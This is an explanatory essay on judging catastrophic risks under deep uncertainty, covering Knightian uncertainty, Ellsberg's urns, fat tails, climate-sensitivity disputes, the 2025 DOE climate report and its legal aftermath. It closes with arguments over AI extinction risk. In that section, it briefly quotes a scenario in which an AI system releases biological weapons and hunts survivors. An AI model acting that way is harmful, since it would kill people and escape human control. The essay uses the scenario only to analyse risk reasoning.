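# Low-probability catastrophes under deep uncertainty, and the argument that they are too complex to assess

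## Risk, uncertainty and the argument from complexity

Low-probability catastrophes are events that would do very great harm but may well never happen, such as a pandemic far deadlier than any on record, the collapse of a large ice sheet, a nuclear war, or the loss of human control over advanced AI systems. The gravest are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention. They can estimate the odds of a flood on a river with two centuries of gauge readings. Other disasters have no close precedent and would arise in systems whose behaviour nobody can forecast in detail, such as the climate, the world economy, or a society full of AI. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts disagree about how to reason about risks when past records are inadequate. One recurring argument,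 made about both the climate and AI, is that such systems are too complex for anyone to assess their risks, so expensive protection is unjustified.

### Odds that people can and cannot measure

Much of the vocabulary goes back to Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight asked why competition does not eliminate profit, and concluded that profit comes from a kind of ignorance that no firm can insure against. His example of harmless ignorance is the champagne trade, where some bottles burst in the cellar. No producer can tell which ones will burst, but the proportion hardly changes, so the producer adds the loss to the price like the cost of labour. Fire insurance does the same across many owners, because an insurer can price the risk without knowing which buildings will burn.

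Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group. He wrote that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all", because business can turn it into a fixed cost. People can calculate the odds on a die and get the odds of a house fire from statistics, but a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has only an estimate, because he has no set of similar decisions to count. He still forms a view and judges how far to trust it.

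The border between risk and uncertainty is not sharp, as Knight pointed out. Nothing is wholly unique, so anyone with a loose enough standard of similarity can find past cases to count, such as other firms' factory extensions. The set of past cases used to estimate how often an event happens is called a reference class. For unusual hazards, several reference classes may seem equally suitable and give quite different frequencies.

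Arguments about catastrophe tend to conflate risk classes with specific outcomes, and the champagne cellar also illustrates the difference. A risk class is a kind of harmful event, such as bottles bursting. A specific outcome is one particular course of events, with its time, place, size and cause, such as one bottle bursting in the third rack on a night in March. The producer knows a good deal about the class and almost nothing about the specific outcome. However, that knowledge comes from thousands of earlier bottles, and there is no comparable record of earlier industrial civilisations.

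Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew the boundary more starkly. In his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain and the weather was moderately so. The prospect of a European war was uncertain, as were the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." But people have to act anyway, he wrote, so they behave as if they had added up the possible advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability.

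Policy analysts now use the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model connects the driving forces, which probabilities to put into that model, or how to value the possible outcomes. This definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND. It is broader than Knightian uncertainty because it includes disagreement, even when every party feels sure of its own numbers, and the disagreement may be about values. Two ministries that accept the same odds of a dam failure still face deep uncertainty if they cannot agree on how to weigh deaths in 2090 against jobs today.

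### Two urns

Some theorists deny that unmeasurable odds exist, at least for a rational person. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, sets out their case before attacking it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed inferring people's beliefs from the bets they would accept. On his proposal, someone who will bet at two to one has a degree of belief of one third. The statistician Leonard Savage later listed axioms of consistent choice and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they had a probability for every event, and so treats all uncertainty as risk.

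The economist G. L. S. Shackle imagined a cricket match in which the captains throw a die to decide who bats first, Australia if it shows a one and England if it shows any other number. He thought the only meaningful answer to the question of who will bat first was "We do not know." Ellsberg replied that most people could do better, since they would bet on England and offer good odds. This case is easy because a die has known frequencies, but people may also bet on events for which no statistics exist. If their bets are consistent with one another, an observer can infer probabilities from them.

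People's bets do not always imply consistent probabilities. Suppose that one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the player does not know. The player chooses an urn, draws one ball and wins $100 if it matches a colour named in advance. Most people choose the first urn whether that colour is red or black.

No set of probabilities fits both choices. The choice on red implies that the player puts the chance of red in the unknown urn below 50 per cent, say at 45 per cent. Every ball that is not red is black, so the chance of black there must be 55 per cent, and the player ought to switch to the unknown urn when black pays. Someone who avoids that urn both times treats two chances that must add up to 100 per cent as if they came to less. A minority prefer the unknown urn both times, which treats the two chances as if they came to more.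 Ellsberg tried the puzzle on economists and statisticians in seminars and gave them time to reconsider. Some felt guilty and went back to their analysis. Others, including Savage, whose axioms those answers violate, knowingly kept their answers.

According to Ellsberg, many people in this position act as if the worst case were somewhat likelier than their best estimate implies, though they do not expect it to happen. On the best guess about the unknown urn, the bet is worth $50 on average. In the worst case, the urn holds no ball of the winning colour and the bet is worth nothing. A player who gives the best guess a weight of 80 per cent and the worst case 20 per cent values the bet at $40, whichever colour pays, and so prefers the known urn, where the bet is worth $50. Whether this is prudent or mistaken is still disputed. The statistician Howard Raiffa thought people needed more training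 in the axioms.

The unknown urn involves two kinds of uncertainty. Its composition is fixed but unknown to the player, who could learn it by counting the balls. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and could in principle be reduced by finding out more. Which ball the player draws is a matter of chance, and would remain so after the count. Knight added an intermediate case, in which the player may look into the urn but not count the balls, and so forms an estimate. He also conceded that someone who knew every cause at work could predict even the roll of a die, so the line between chance and ignorance depends partly on what anyone is able to find out.

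On a single draw the distinction can look idle, because a player with no reason to favour either colour will call red an even chance in both urns. Over ten draws, with the ball put back each time, it is anything but idle. The known urn gives ten reds in a row about once in a thousand tries ($1/2^{10}$). If every composition of the unknown urn from 0 to 100 red balls is equally probable, the figure is

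$$\frac{1}{101}\sum_{k=0}^{100}\left(\frac{k}{100}\right)^{10}\approx 0.095,$$

or nearly one in ten. The urn may happen to be mostly red, and then every draw shares the same bias. So doubt about the odds can make extreme runs far more probable than the same odds would if the player knew them firmly.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for how probable something is and how well founded the judgement is. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent, "likely" 66 to 100, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66, "unlikely" 0 to 33, "very unlikely" 0 to 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and has no percentages. IPCC authors choose a confidence level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and how far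 experts agree.

In that language, red is about as likely as not in both urns, with very high confidence for the known urn and low confidence for the unknown one. Similarly, an official who hears that a dam failure is very unlikely should ask how much evidence supports the estimate, because if there is little, the next survey could raise or lower it substantially.

### Averages and extremes

The usual way to combine odds and stakes is to calculate expected value. This is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a town has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood that would cost $50 million, and faces no other flood risk, its expected loss is $500,000 a year. By this measure, a wall that prevents the flood is worth building if it costs $300,000 a year, but not if it costs $700,000.

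An average of this kind is a good guide when a decision-maker faces many such choices and their gains and losses offset each other. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single decision as wholly isolated, unless it put a whole fortune or a life at stake.

Expected value is also hard to estimate when a hazard has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as losses grow, so extreme losses contribute heavily to the average. In a hypothetical example, each tenfold increase in the loss cuts its yearly probability by a factor of 10 for a fat-tailed hazard, compared with a factor of 1,000 for a thin-tailed one.

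| Loss | Thin tail: yearly chance | Adds to expected loss | Fat tail: yearly chance | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10 | $100,000 | 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 1 in 100 | $100,000 |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 million | $10 | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | $0.10 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |

With the thin tail, small losses account for almost all of the expected loss, and they will show up in a few decades of records. With the fat tail, the two largest losses make up half of the expected total of $400,000 a year, but a town that kept records for a century would have about a 90% chance of seeing neither.

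### The four steps

Against this background it is possible to state the complexity argument exactly. It has four steps:

1. The system is complex: many parts interact, and small differences can grow into large ones.
2. So nobody can predict its specific outcomes.
3. So nobody can assess its risks.
4. So costly action against those risks is unwarranted.

Some critics of climate policy base this kind of argument on the limits of climate models, such as the wide range of estimates for climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air). The economist Tyler Cowen has made a related argument about AI.

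The inference from complexity to unpredictable outcomes is well supported. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 noted commentators to describe American life in the 1990s. According to Lempert and colleagues, some of the predictions were accurate in overall concept, but rarely in detail. One writer foresaw that most businesses would communicate by electric transmissions, while another expected that three hours would be a long working day. The essays were commissioned to entertain, so they are weak evidence, and they can be used on either side of the argument's next step. Some commentators got the outline right, which suggests that broad kinds of change are easier to foresee than particular events, but nobody in 1893 could have known which of the 74 to believe.

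Step three is an inference from the unpredictability of specific outcomes to the claim that a whole class of risks cannot be assessed. This does not follow in general. The champagne producer cannot predict which bottles will burst, but he can assess his loss very well. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the producer has past bottles to count and the cricket captains have a symmetrical die, while we have neither for a warming planet or a new kind of AI system. But this reply relies on a different premise, that we lack any good basis for judging the class. That is Knightian uncertainty, and complexity alone does not establish it, so the defender has to show that it applies to the hazard in question.

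Step four needs the further premise that, without an assessment, the right default is to spend nothing. This premise has some support, because the costs of protection are immediate and fairly certain, and there is no limit to the disasters that people can imagine but nobody can assess. A society that paid to prevent them all would go bankrupt. But as Keynes remarked, people must act whether or not they can calculate. He noted that they cope partly by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. Doing nothing can rest on the same assumption, in which case it also depends on a forecast. People who believe the future is unpredictable are not committed to inaction either. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) start from problems too complex and contingent for definitive predictions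 and ask how leaders can avoid paralysis.

Three rival positions each reject a step of the argument. People who assign probabilities reject step three, because they count a careful judgement expressed as betting odds as an assessment, even when the evidence is weak. Advocates of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm, can accept step three but reject step four. Advocates of robust policies, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures even if they are the best in none, also reject step four because, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a decision-maker can compare policies without first settling on a best-estimate future.

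## The argument that the climate is too complex to predict

The leading scientific critics of climate policy accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They dispute how well anyone knows the amount of warming, and whether that knowledge justifies large cuts in emissions. Their case is more careful than the bare four-step argument, and some of its objections are much stronger than others.

After Climategate, the 2009 affair in which hackers published climate scientists' emails, the American climatologist Judith Curry came to think that her field was hiding and simplifying its uncertainties, as Curry (2015) recalls in *Stalking the uncertainty monster*. She then wrote *Climate Science and the Uncertainty Monster* with Peter Webster, and its abstract appears in Curry (2011), *Uncertainty Monster paper in press*. The paper's "monster" is the confusion that arises where knowledge and ignorance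 meet, which scientists can hide, oversimplify or learn to live with. In a talk on the paper, Curry (2011), in *Uncertainty monster visits MIT*, traced the uncertainty of climate models to three sources. A model may leave out or misrepresent important processes, its numerical settings may be wrong, and nobody knows the exact state from which the simulation should start.

In *Climate Uncertainty and Risk* (2023), Curry argues that governments have treated climate change as a well-defined problem with one solution, rapid emission cuts, when it is closely tied to poverty, energy supply and land use. She prefers adaptation and flexible policies that do not depend on a forecast. In an essay on the same theme, she draws on Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, on which the third step of the complexity argument relies. She accepts the fourth step only in part, because she objects to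 one costly kind of protection but recommends others.

The physicist Steven Koonin, an energy official under President Obama, argues in *Unsettled* (2021) that human activity alters the energy flowing through the climate system by only about 1 per cent. He thinks scientists do not understand the other 99 per cent precisely enough to isolate the effect of so small a change.

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, recruited Curry, Koonin and three other sceptics of mainstream assessments to a Climate Working Group. The group's report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Christy, Curry and colleagues, 2025), is the fullest recent statement of the sceptical case. It states that the world's several dozen climate models "offer little guidance" on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

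### Chaos and averages

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run stayed close to the old one at first, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are chaotic. No network of instruments can measure the whole atmosphere perfectly, so chaos limits detailed weather forecasts to roughly two weeks.

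Projecting the climate of 2100 is a different task from forecasting next month's weather, so being unable to do the second does not show that the first is impossible. A weather forecast is an initial-value problem, in which the forecaster starts from today's atmosphere and works out what it will do next. A climate projection is mainly a boundary-value problem, in which the forecaster works out how average weather changes when an outside influence changes, such as the strength of sunlight or the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists call such an influence a forcing.

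The seasons illustrate the difference between predicting weather and predicting climate. A forecaster in Chicago cannot know in January whether it will rain on 15 July, but can be confident that July will be warmer because the city will receive far more sunlight. Energy conservation keeps the averages within bounds, even though chaos moves heat around within the climate system. A planet that absorbs more energy than it radiates warms, and it radiates more as it warms, until the two flows balance.

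Modellers have also tested this directly with the Community Earth System Model Large Ensemble, which Kay, Deser and colleagues described in 2015. They ran one model 30 times under identical forcings and changed only the starting air temperatures, by amounts too small for any thermometer to detect. The day-to-day weather soon differed completely between runs. Global warming by 2100 was nearly the same in all of them, although regional trends over a few decades varied a good deal.

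Those regional differences support part of Curry's complaint. The oceans' starting state affects the climate for decades, so a projection for one region in 2045 depends on initial conditions as well as forcings. The experiment also shows only what chaos does inside one model, whose physics may be wrong. The comparison with the seasons is limited because people have seen many summers but have never seen carbon dioxide double in an industrial age. Chaos does not prevent scientists from estimating the average response, but they need other evidence to determine its size.

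### Clouds and tuning

The sceptics' argument is much stronger when it comes to clouds. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself warm the surface by slightly more than 1°C. That warming sets off other changes, called feedbacks, which amplify or weaken it. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Christy and colleagues note that some simple estimates of the total warming with these two feedbacks are around 2°C. Whether the total is much higher than that depends mainly on clouds.

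Low clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while high thin clouds warm it by trapping heat. Whether clouds increase or reduce warming therefore depends on how their height, extent, ice content and droplet size change as the planet warms. Models cannot simulate these changes directly because most clouds are far smaller than the boxes into which models divide the atmosphere. A typical model divides the land surface into squares about 100 km wide, with 30 or more layers of air above each one. Modellers represent clouds with approximate formulas and adjust the settings, or parameters, until the simulated climate resembles the real one, a process called tuning.

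Christy and colleagues consider even the direction of the cloud feedback very uncertain. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2021), however, concluded with high confidence that clouds amplify warming overall, largely because satellite records and finer-scale simulations had improved since its previous report. How much they amplify it remains one of the largest unknowns in climate science.

Tuning creates a separate problem. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner, two modellers at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, reported in 2020 that they had adjusted their model's cloud feedbacks to aim for a climate sensitivity of about 3°C, so that the model would match the recorded warming. The sceptics are correct that such a match is weak evidence of the model's accuracy. But the IPCC did not derive its latest range for climate sensitivity from model simulations, as Christy and colleagues themselves point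 out, so the criticism does not apply directly to that range.

The models also disagree. In the generation of models used for the IPCC's Fifth Assessment (2013), sensitivities ranged from 2.0 to 4.7°C. In the next generation they ranged from 1.8 to 5.7°C, mostly because many modelling groups had changed how they represented clouds. The simulated average temperature of the Earth before 1880 also varies by about 3°C between models, three times the warming of the twentieth century. Modellers can answer that a bathroom scale which reads 3 kg too high still shows whether its owner has gained weight. That reply is fair for global warming but weaker for ice, because ice melts at a fixed temperature.

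On average, the models have also overstated the rate of warming. Christy and colleagues cite a comparison by two of them, McKitrick and Christy, who found that every model they examined overpredicted the average observed warming of the lower and middle atmosphere from 1979 to 2014. At the surface, the models with low sensitivity match the record since 1980 reasonably well, and the others show too much warming. The IPCC partly agrees. It has medium confidence that models exaggerated warming in the upper tropical atmosphere by at least 0.1°C per decade, but adds that the effects of oversensitive models, errors about pollution and natural fluctuations are hard to separate.

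Evidence that climate models overestimate warming is useful, but it counts against the complexity argument. If the error is consistent, forecasters can correct for it by lowering their estimates. Anyone who says that the models overestimate warming is comparing them with a better estimate, and so is already assessing the risk.

### How past projections turned out

Modellers can tune a simulation to match past temperatures, so a stricter test is to compare its projections with temperatures measured after their publication. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake, Abbott and Schmidt, 2020) applied this test to 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007.

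The researchers compared the projections with observations in two ways, because a projection can fail if the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or if the modellers misjudged how much gas people would emit. When they compared temperature over time, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. When they compared warming per unit of forcing, which removes most of the error about emissions, 14 were consistent. For example, the middle scenario in a projection that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988 overstated warming by about half, mainly because it assumed too much growth in methane and in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

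The result is strong evidence that the global average temperature is predictable over a few decades. That is the easiest quantity to get right, so the result does not show that models can predict rainfall in Kenya or the fate of an ice sheet. The 17 projections were not independent, since later modellers built on earlier work. The study also excludes the newest generation of models, some of which predict more warming than their predecessors for the same rise in carbon dioxide. A good 30-year forecast is also weak evidence about the slow part of the response, which takes centuries.

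### Forty years of climate sensitivity

The sceptics' most quotable fact is that the estimated range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1979. In 1979 a committee under the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. In 2013, after decades of research and vast growth in computing power, the IPCC gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

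Part of the explanation lies in the arithmetic of feedbacks. If a doubling of carbon dioxide causes 1.2°C of warming on its own, and feedbacks return a fraction $f$ of any warming as further warming, the total is

$$\Delta T=\frac{1.2}{1-f}.$$

A feedback fraction $f$ of 0.5 gives 2.4°C of warming, 0.6 gives 3°C, 0.7 gives 4°C and 0.8 gives 6°C. Equal increases in $f$ produce larger and larger increases in warming, so even a good measurement of $f$ leaves a wide range of possible temperatures, which extends further above the central estimate than below it. Lewandowsky and colleagues have argued that such uncertainty raises the expected damage.

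The climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is hard to estimate from historical records, because burning fossil fuels also releases aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight and cool the surface. The warming of the twentieth century is consistent with either low sensitivity and little aerosol cooling or high sensitivity and a lot of aerosol cooling.

Although the ranges are identical, the evidence behind them also changed. Charney's committee relied largely on the work of two modelling groups. In 2020, Sherwood and colleagues' *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* combined three bodies of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past, such as the last ice age. Each is weak alone. If, for illustration, each supported a sensitivity of 1.5°C only a fifth as well as 3°C,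 and their errors were independent, together they would support the lower value only $1/5^3$, or one 125th, as well. The paper arrived at a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, and the IPCC relied heavily on it when narrowing its own range the following year.

| Assessment | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Charney committee, 1979 | 3.0°C | 1.5–4.5°C |
| IPCC Fifth Assessment, 2013 | none given | 1.5–4.5°C |
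| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 3.1°C | 2.6–3.9°C |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment, 2021 | 3.0°C | 2.5–4.0°C |
| Lewis, 2022 | 2.2°C | 1.8–2.7°C |

The last row comes from Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher who reworked the analysis by Sherwood and colleagues. He objected to errors of method, outdated inputs and subjective starting probabilities in their calculation. The two sides were still exchanging papers in 2025. They also disagree about the tropical Pacific, where the pattern of surface warming affects how efficiently the Earth sheds heat. In most model projections, this pattern changes and brings extra warming. Christy and colleagues reply that the observed trend has gone the other way.

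If Lewis is right, the danger is smaller than the IPCC thinks, but his result doesn't support the claim that nobody can assess it. His likely range is 0.9°C wide, compared with 1.5°C for the IPCC. Christy and colleagues also treat sensitivity as a guide to policy. In the economic models they cite, a value below 2°C justifies no emission controls, while a value above 4.5°C strengthens the case for immediate and aggressive controls. They add that a precise estimate is impossible, "so policy making needs to account for the uncertainty". That is reasonable, but accounting for the uncertainty requires judging how probable the low and high values are.

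### Natural variability

Even a perfect temperature record would not show what caused the warming. Ocean currents vary over cycles of perhaps 60 to 80 years, and the recent rapid warming has lasted about 50. Christy and colleagues argue that a natural upswing could account for a good part of it. Models also produce these swings, but at different times in each run, so the swings cancel out when researchers average many runs. Some studies the group cite attribute 40 per cent or more of the warming in the later twentieth century to internal variability. The group also point to strong warming between 1905 and 1945, when carbon dioxide rose only slightly, and to disputed records of the Sun's output.

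The IPCC estimates that humans caused 0.8 to 1.3°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. It estimates that internal variability changed the temperature by at most 0.2°C in either direction, or up to 0.4°C from the bottom of a cycle to the top. A swing of 0.4°C is large enough to distort a 30-year trend but too small to produce all of the warming.

Climate scientists also use where the heat has gone to identify what caused the warming. When Curry and Webster questioned the IPCC's statement that greenhouse gases had very likely caused most of the warming since 1950, RealClimate (2012), a blog run by climate scientists, replied that the conclusion rested on several patterns. The upper atmosphere had cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, and the oceans had gained heat. A brighter Sun should have warmed both layers of the atmosphere, and an ocean cycle that warmed the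 air by releasing stored heat should have left the oceans cooler. Greenhouse gases fit both observations. This reasoning relies on physics and doesn't require a forecast for any particular year. It is the strongest answer to the claim that natural variability makes the cause unknowable.

Since about 2015 the Earth has reflected noticeably less sunlight, for reasons that are still unclear. According to Christy and colleagues, the extra absorbed energy comes to 1.7 watts per square metre, not far below the 2.33 watts from all the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times. They think a decline in clouds is the most likely explanation and lean towards a natural fluctuation as its cause. James Hansen and Pushker Kharecha attribute the decline partly to a cloud feedback, which would imply that the climate is more sensitive than most scientists believe. So an unexplained observation may as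 easily mean that the danger is larger as that it is smaller.

### The 2025 report and its reviewers

The Department of Energy released the working group's report on 29 July 2025. The department's *Notice of availability* (2025) called the report a draft and invited comments. In the report, the working group thanks anonymous reviewers from the department and its laboratories. The climate scientist Robert Kopp told The Guardian that critics wanted an independent review, concluded that the department would not organise one, and wrote their own in less than a month (*Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science*, 2025). Kopp also said that the group had misrepresented his research.

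Kaplan (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review U.S. DOE Climate Working Group Report*, reports that more than 85 scientists contributed to the resulting document of about 450 pages. Its editors, Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, urged the department to use the assessments of the IPCC and the US National Climate Assessment instead of its own report. They said the evidence that climate change harms health and welfare had grown stronger since 2009. In a separate exercise with dozens of scientists, the news site Carbon Brief counted at least 100 false or misleading statements in the department's report. That count is hard to interpret because it does not separate loose phrasing from errors that would change a conclusion.

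The group's method poses a more basic problem. By its own account, the group had about two months for the draft and chose topics that, in its view, recent assessments had played down or left out. Such a review can uncover neglected evidence, but it cannot give a balanced estimate of the total risk, because the group did not set out to weigh that evidence against everything else.

The criticism did not persuade the authors. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained of "whining and posturing" and said she had seen very little serious or constructive criticism. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. faulted both sides. His *Science is Not Team Sport* described the two documents as the work of a red team and a blue team, and argued that together they showed how not to carry out a scientific assessment. His point has some force, because a contest between selected critics and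 assembled defenders does little to help a reader judge how probable a sensitivity above 4.5°C is.

The US National Academies had meanwhile begun their own study. Their committee asked whether the evidence since 2009 still supported the government's earlier finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, rather than reviewing the working group's report page by page. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (September 2025) concluded that the finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it was now stronger, and that later research had resolved much of what was uncertain in 2009. This matters for the complexity argument because it means that much of the uncertainty was epistemic, so research could reduce it even though the climate remained complex.

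### The endangerment finding

The finding at issue was the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally determined that they endanger public health and welfare. The EPA proposed to withdraw that determination on the day the working group's report appeared. In *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA's Decision*, Spencer (2025), a member of the group, called the report the scientific basis for the proposal. The proposal drew more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*.

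The EPA completed the repeal on 12 February 2026 and abolished all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles at the same time. The proposal had included an alternative justification based on doubts about the science, but the final rule dropped it and relied on arguments about the limits of the agency's legal powers. Three Harvard lawyers, Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), explain this change in *Eliminating the Foundation* and argue that the rule still depends on a scientific judgement that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter.

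That judgement is almost the opposite of the complexity argument. An official who thinks nobody can predict how the climate responds to emissions cannot also be sure that a given cut would make no difference. The working group's report has the same tension, since the group doubts that models can determine how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, yet expects US policies to have "undetectably small direct impacts" on the global climate. The group can defend the second claim by pointing out that one country's vehicles produce a small share of world emissions, but it is then estimating a risk in the ordinary way.

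Opponents sued quickly. A coalition of health and environmental groups filed the first case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists as *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia on 18 February 2026. Twenty-four states, along with counties and cities, followed on 19 March, according to Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP). In April, opponents also asked the EPA itself to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analyses it completed after public comment closed.

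The case has moved slowly. Menton (2026) reports in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that on 22 April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but put off setting a timetable for the main arguments. Menton, who supports the repeal, suspects the judges of stalling until a new president takes office. However, the environmental groups had themselves asked for a 90-day delay so the EPA could reconsider, according to E&E News in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. On 5 October the court refused young plaintiffs' request to suspend the repeal during their challenge, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*. The repeal remains in force, and the court has not yet ruled on whether it is lawful.

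### Doubt as a tactic

Some people have promoted uncertainty because it was useful to them. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small group of American physicists challenged the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming in turn. They connected these campaigns to a strategy that tobacco companies had developed in the 1950s. The companies only had to keep the safety of cigarettes in question, not prove it. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco executive described doubt as the industry's product.

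The sociologist William Freudenburg and two colleagues explained in 2008 that the method works so well because scientific findings are almost always provisional and expressed as probabilities. Opponents who persuade an agency to wait for certainty can therefore delay nearly any regulation for years without winning a scientific argument. In a memo from the early 2000s, the political consultant Frank Luntz warned US Republicans that voters would change their views once they believed the science was settled, and advised keeping the lack of certainty at the centre of the debate. In 2019 Luntz told a committee of senators that he had been wrong about the climate and asked people to stop using the memo.

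Dessler and Kopp compare the 2025 report with the tobacco industry's methods. The comparison concerns the form of the argument and does not show that the authors are insincere. Curry's record suggests that she means what she says. When Lemonick (2010) profiled her for *Scientific American*, her views had already lost her the esteem of colleagues, who were calling her naive or worse. The working group also make at least one claim that could be proved wrong, which they would have no reason to do if they were using doubt only to delay. They doubt a government projection that the sea at Manhattan will rise by a foot between 2020 and 2050, which would require more than twice the current rate, and they write that it should be clear in a decade or so who is right.

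A person's motive for making an argument does not affect whether its premises are true or its inferences valid. The Max Planck modellers tuned the clouds in their model to a chosen climate sensitivity, even if oil companies find that convenient, and the inference from unpredictable weather to unknowable risk fails whoever makes it. Sceptics also mistake motive for evidence when they dismiss mainstream research because the researchers want funding or favour regulation.

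Motives matter when readers have to take a claim on trust. Few people can check whether a chapter on hurricanes omits inconvenient studies, so it is sensible to ask who chose the evidence and whether independent experts examined it before publication. Unsatisfactory answers are a reason to check the claims more carefully, which has to be done against the data.

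## The argument that no one can foresee what AI will do

The debate over whether AI could destroy humanity has much less evidence to draw on than the debate over how far the planet will warm, which has a shared body of physics and more than a century of temperature records. Two well-known essays treat that lack of knowledge as a reason not to restrict AI, but they make different claims. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog Marginal Revolution on 27 March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) says he thinks nobody can foresee where so radical a technology will lead, and that society should go ahead with it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), makes the narrower claim that the published estimates of the chance of extinction have too weak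 a basis to justify laws that limit people's freedom.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen observes that most living Americans have known only physical safety under American dominance and fairly slow technological change. He expects AI to end the slow change, and thinks hardly anyone is ready for that. His model for what may follow is the printing press, which helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone who could rerun history would still choose to have the press.

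Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what coal and oil would do to the world. Cowen infers that people can imperfectly predict a radical technology's short-term effects, but not its medium-term or long-term ones. So he declines to debate predictions of extinction on their own terms. He writes that "radical agnosticism is the correct response, where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely."

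He also argues that intelligent people talk themselves into fear because destruction is easy to describe, while the countless adjustments that keep a society working are hard to picture in advance. Someone who reasons about the future from a blank slate will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they think about it.

This is a real hazard with detailed stories about AI, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes one of its endings, in which an AI system releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and drones then hunt down the survivors. Cowen is right that this exact course of events is very improbable, as any story with so many details must be. But many improbable stories can have a much higher combined probability. For example, a hundred mutually exclusive stories with a probability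 of 0.1 per cent each add up to 10 per cent.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Cowen in a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. (MR is Marginal Revolution.) The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will turn out fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship, 100 miles long, on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

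Alexander writes that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries three. One relies on a low base rate. Almost nothing has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so the chance that AI will kill everyone must be very low unless someone has strong evidence otherwise, and under radical uncertainty nobody does. Alexander answers that the base rate depends on what one counts. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture began, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and each time the new species wiped out the old one, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

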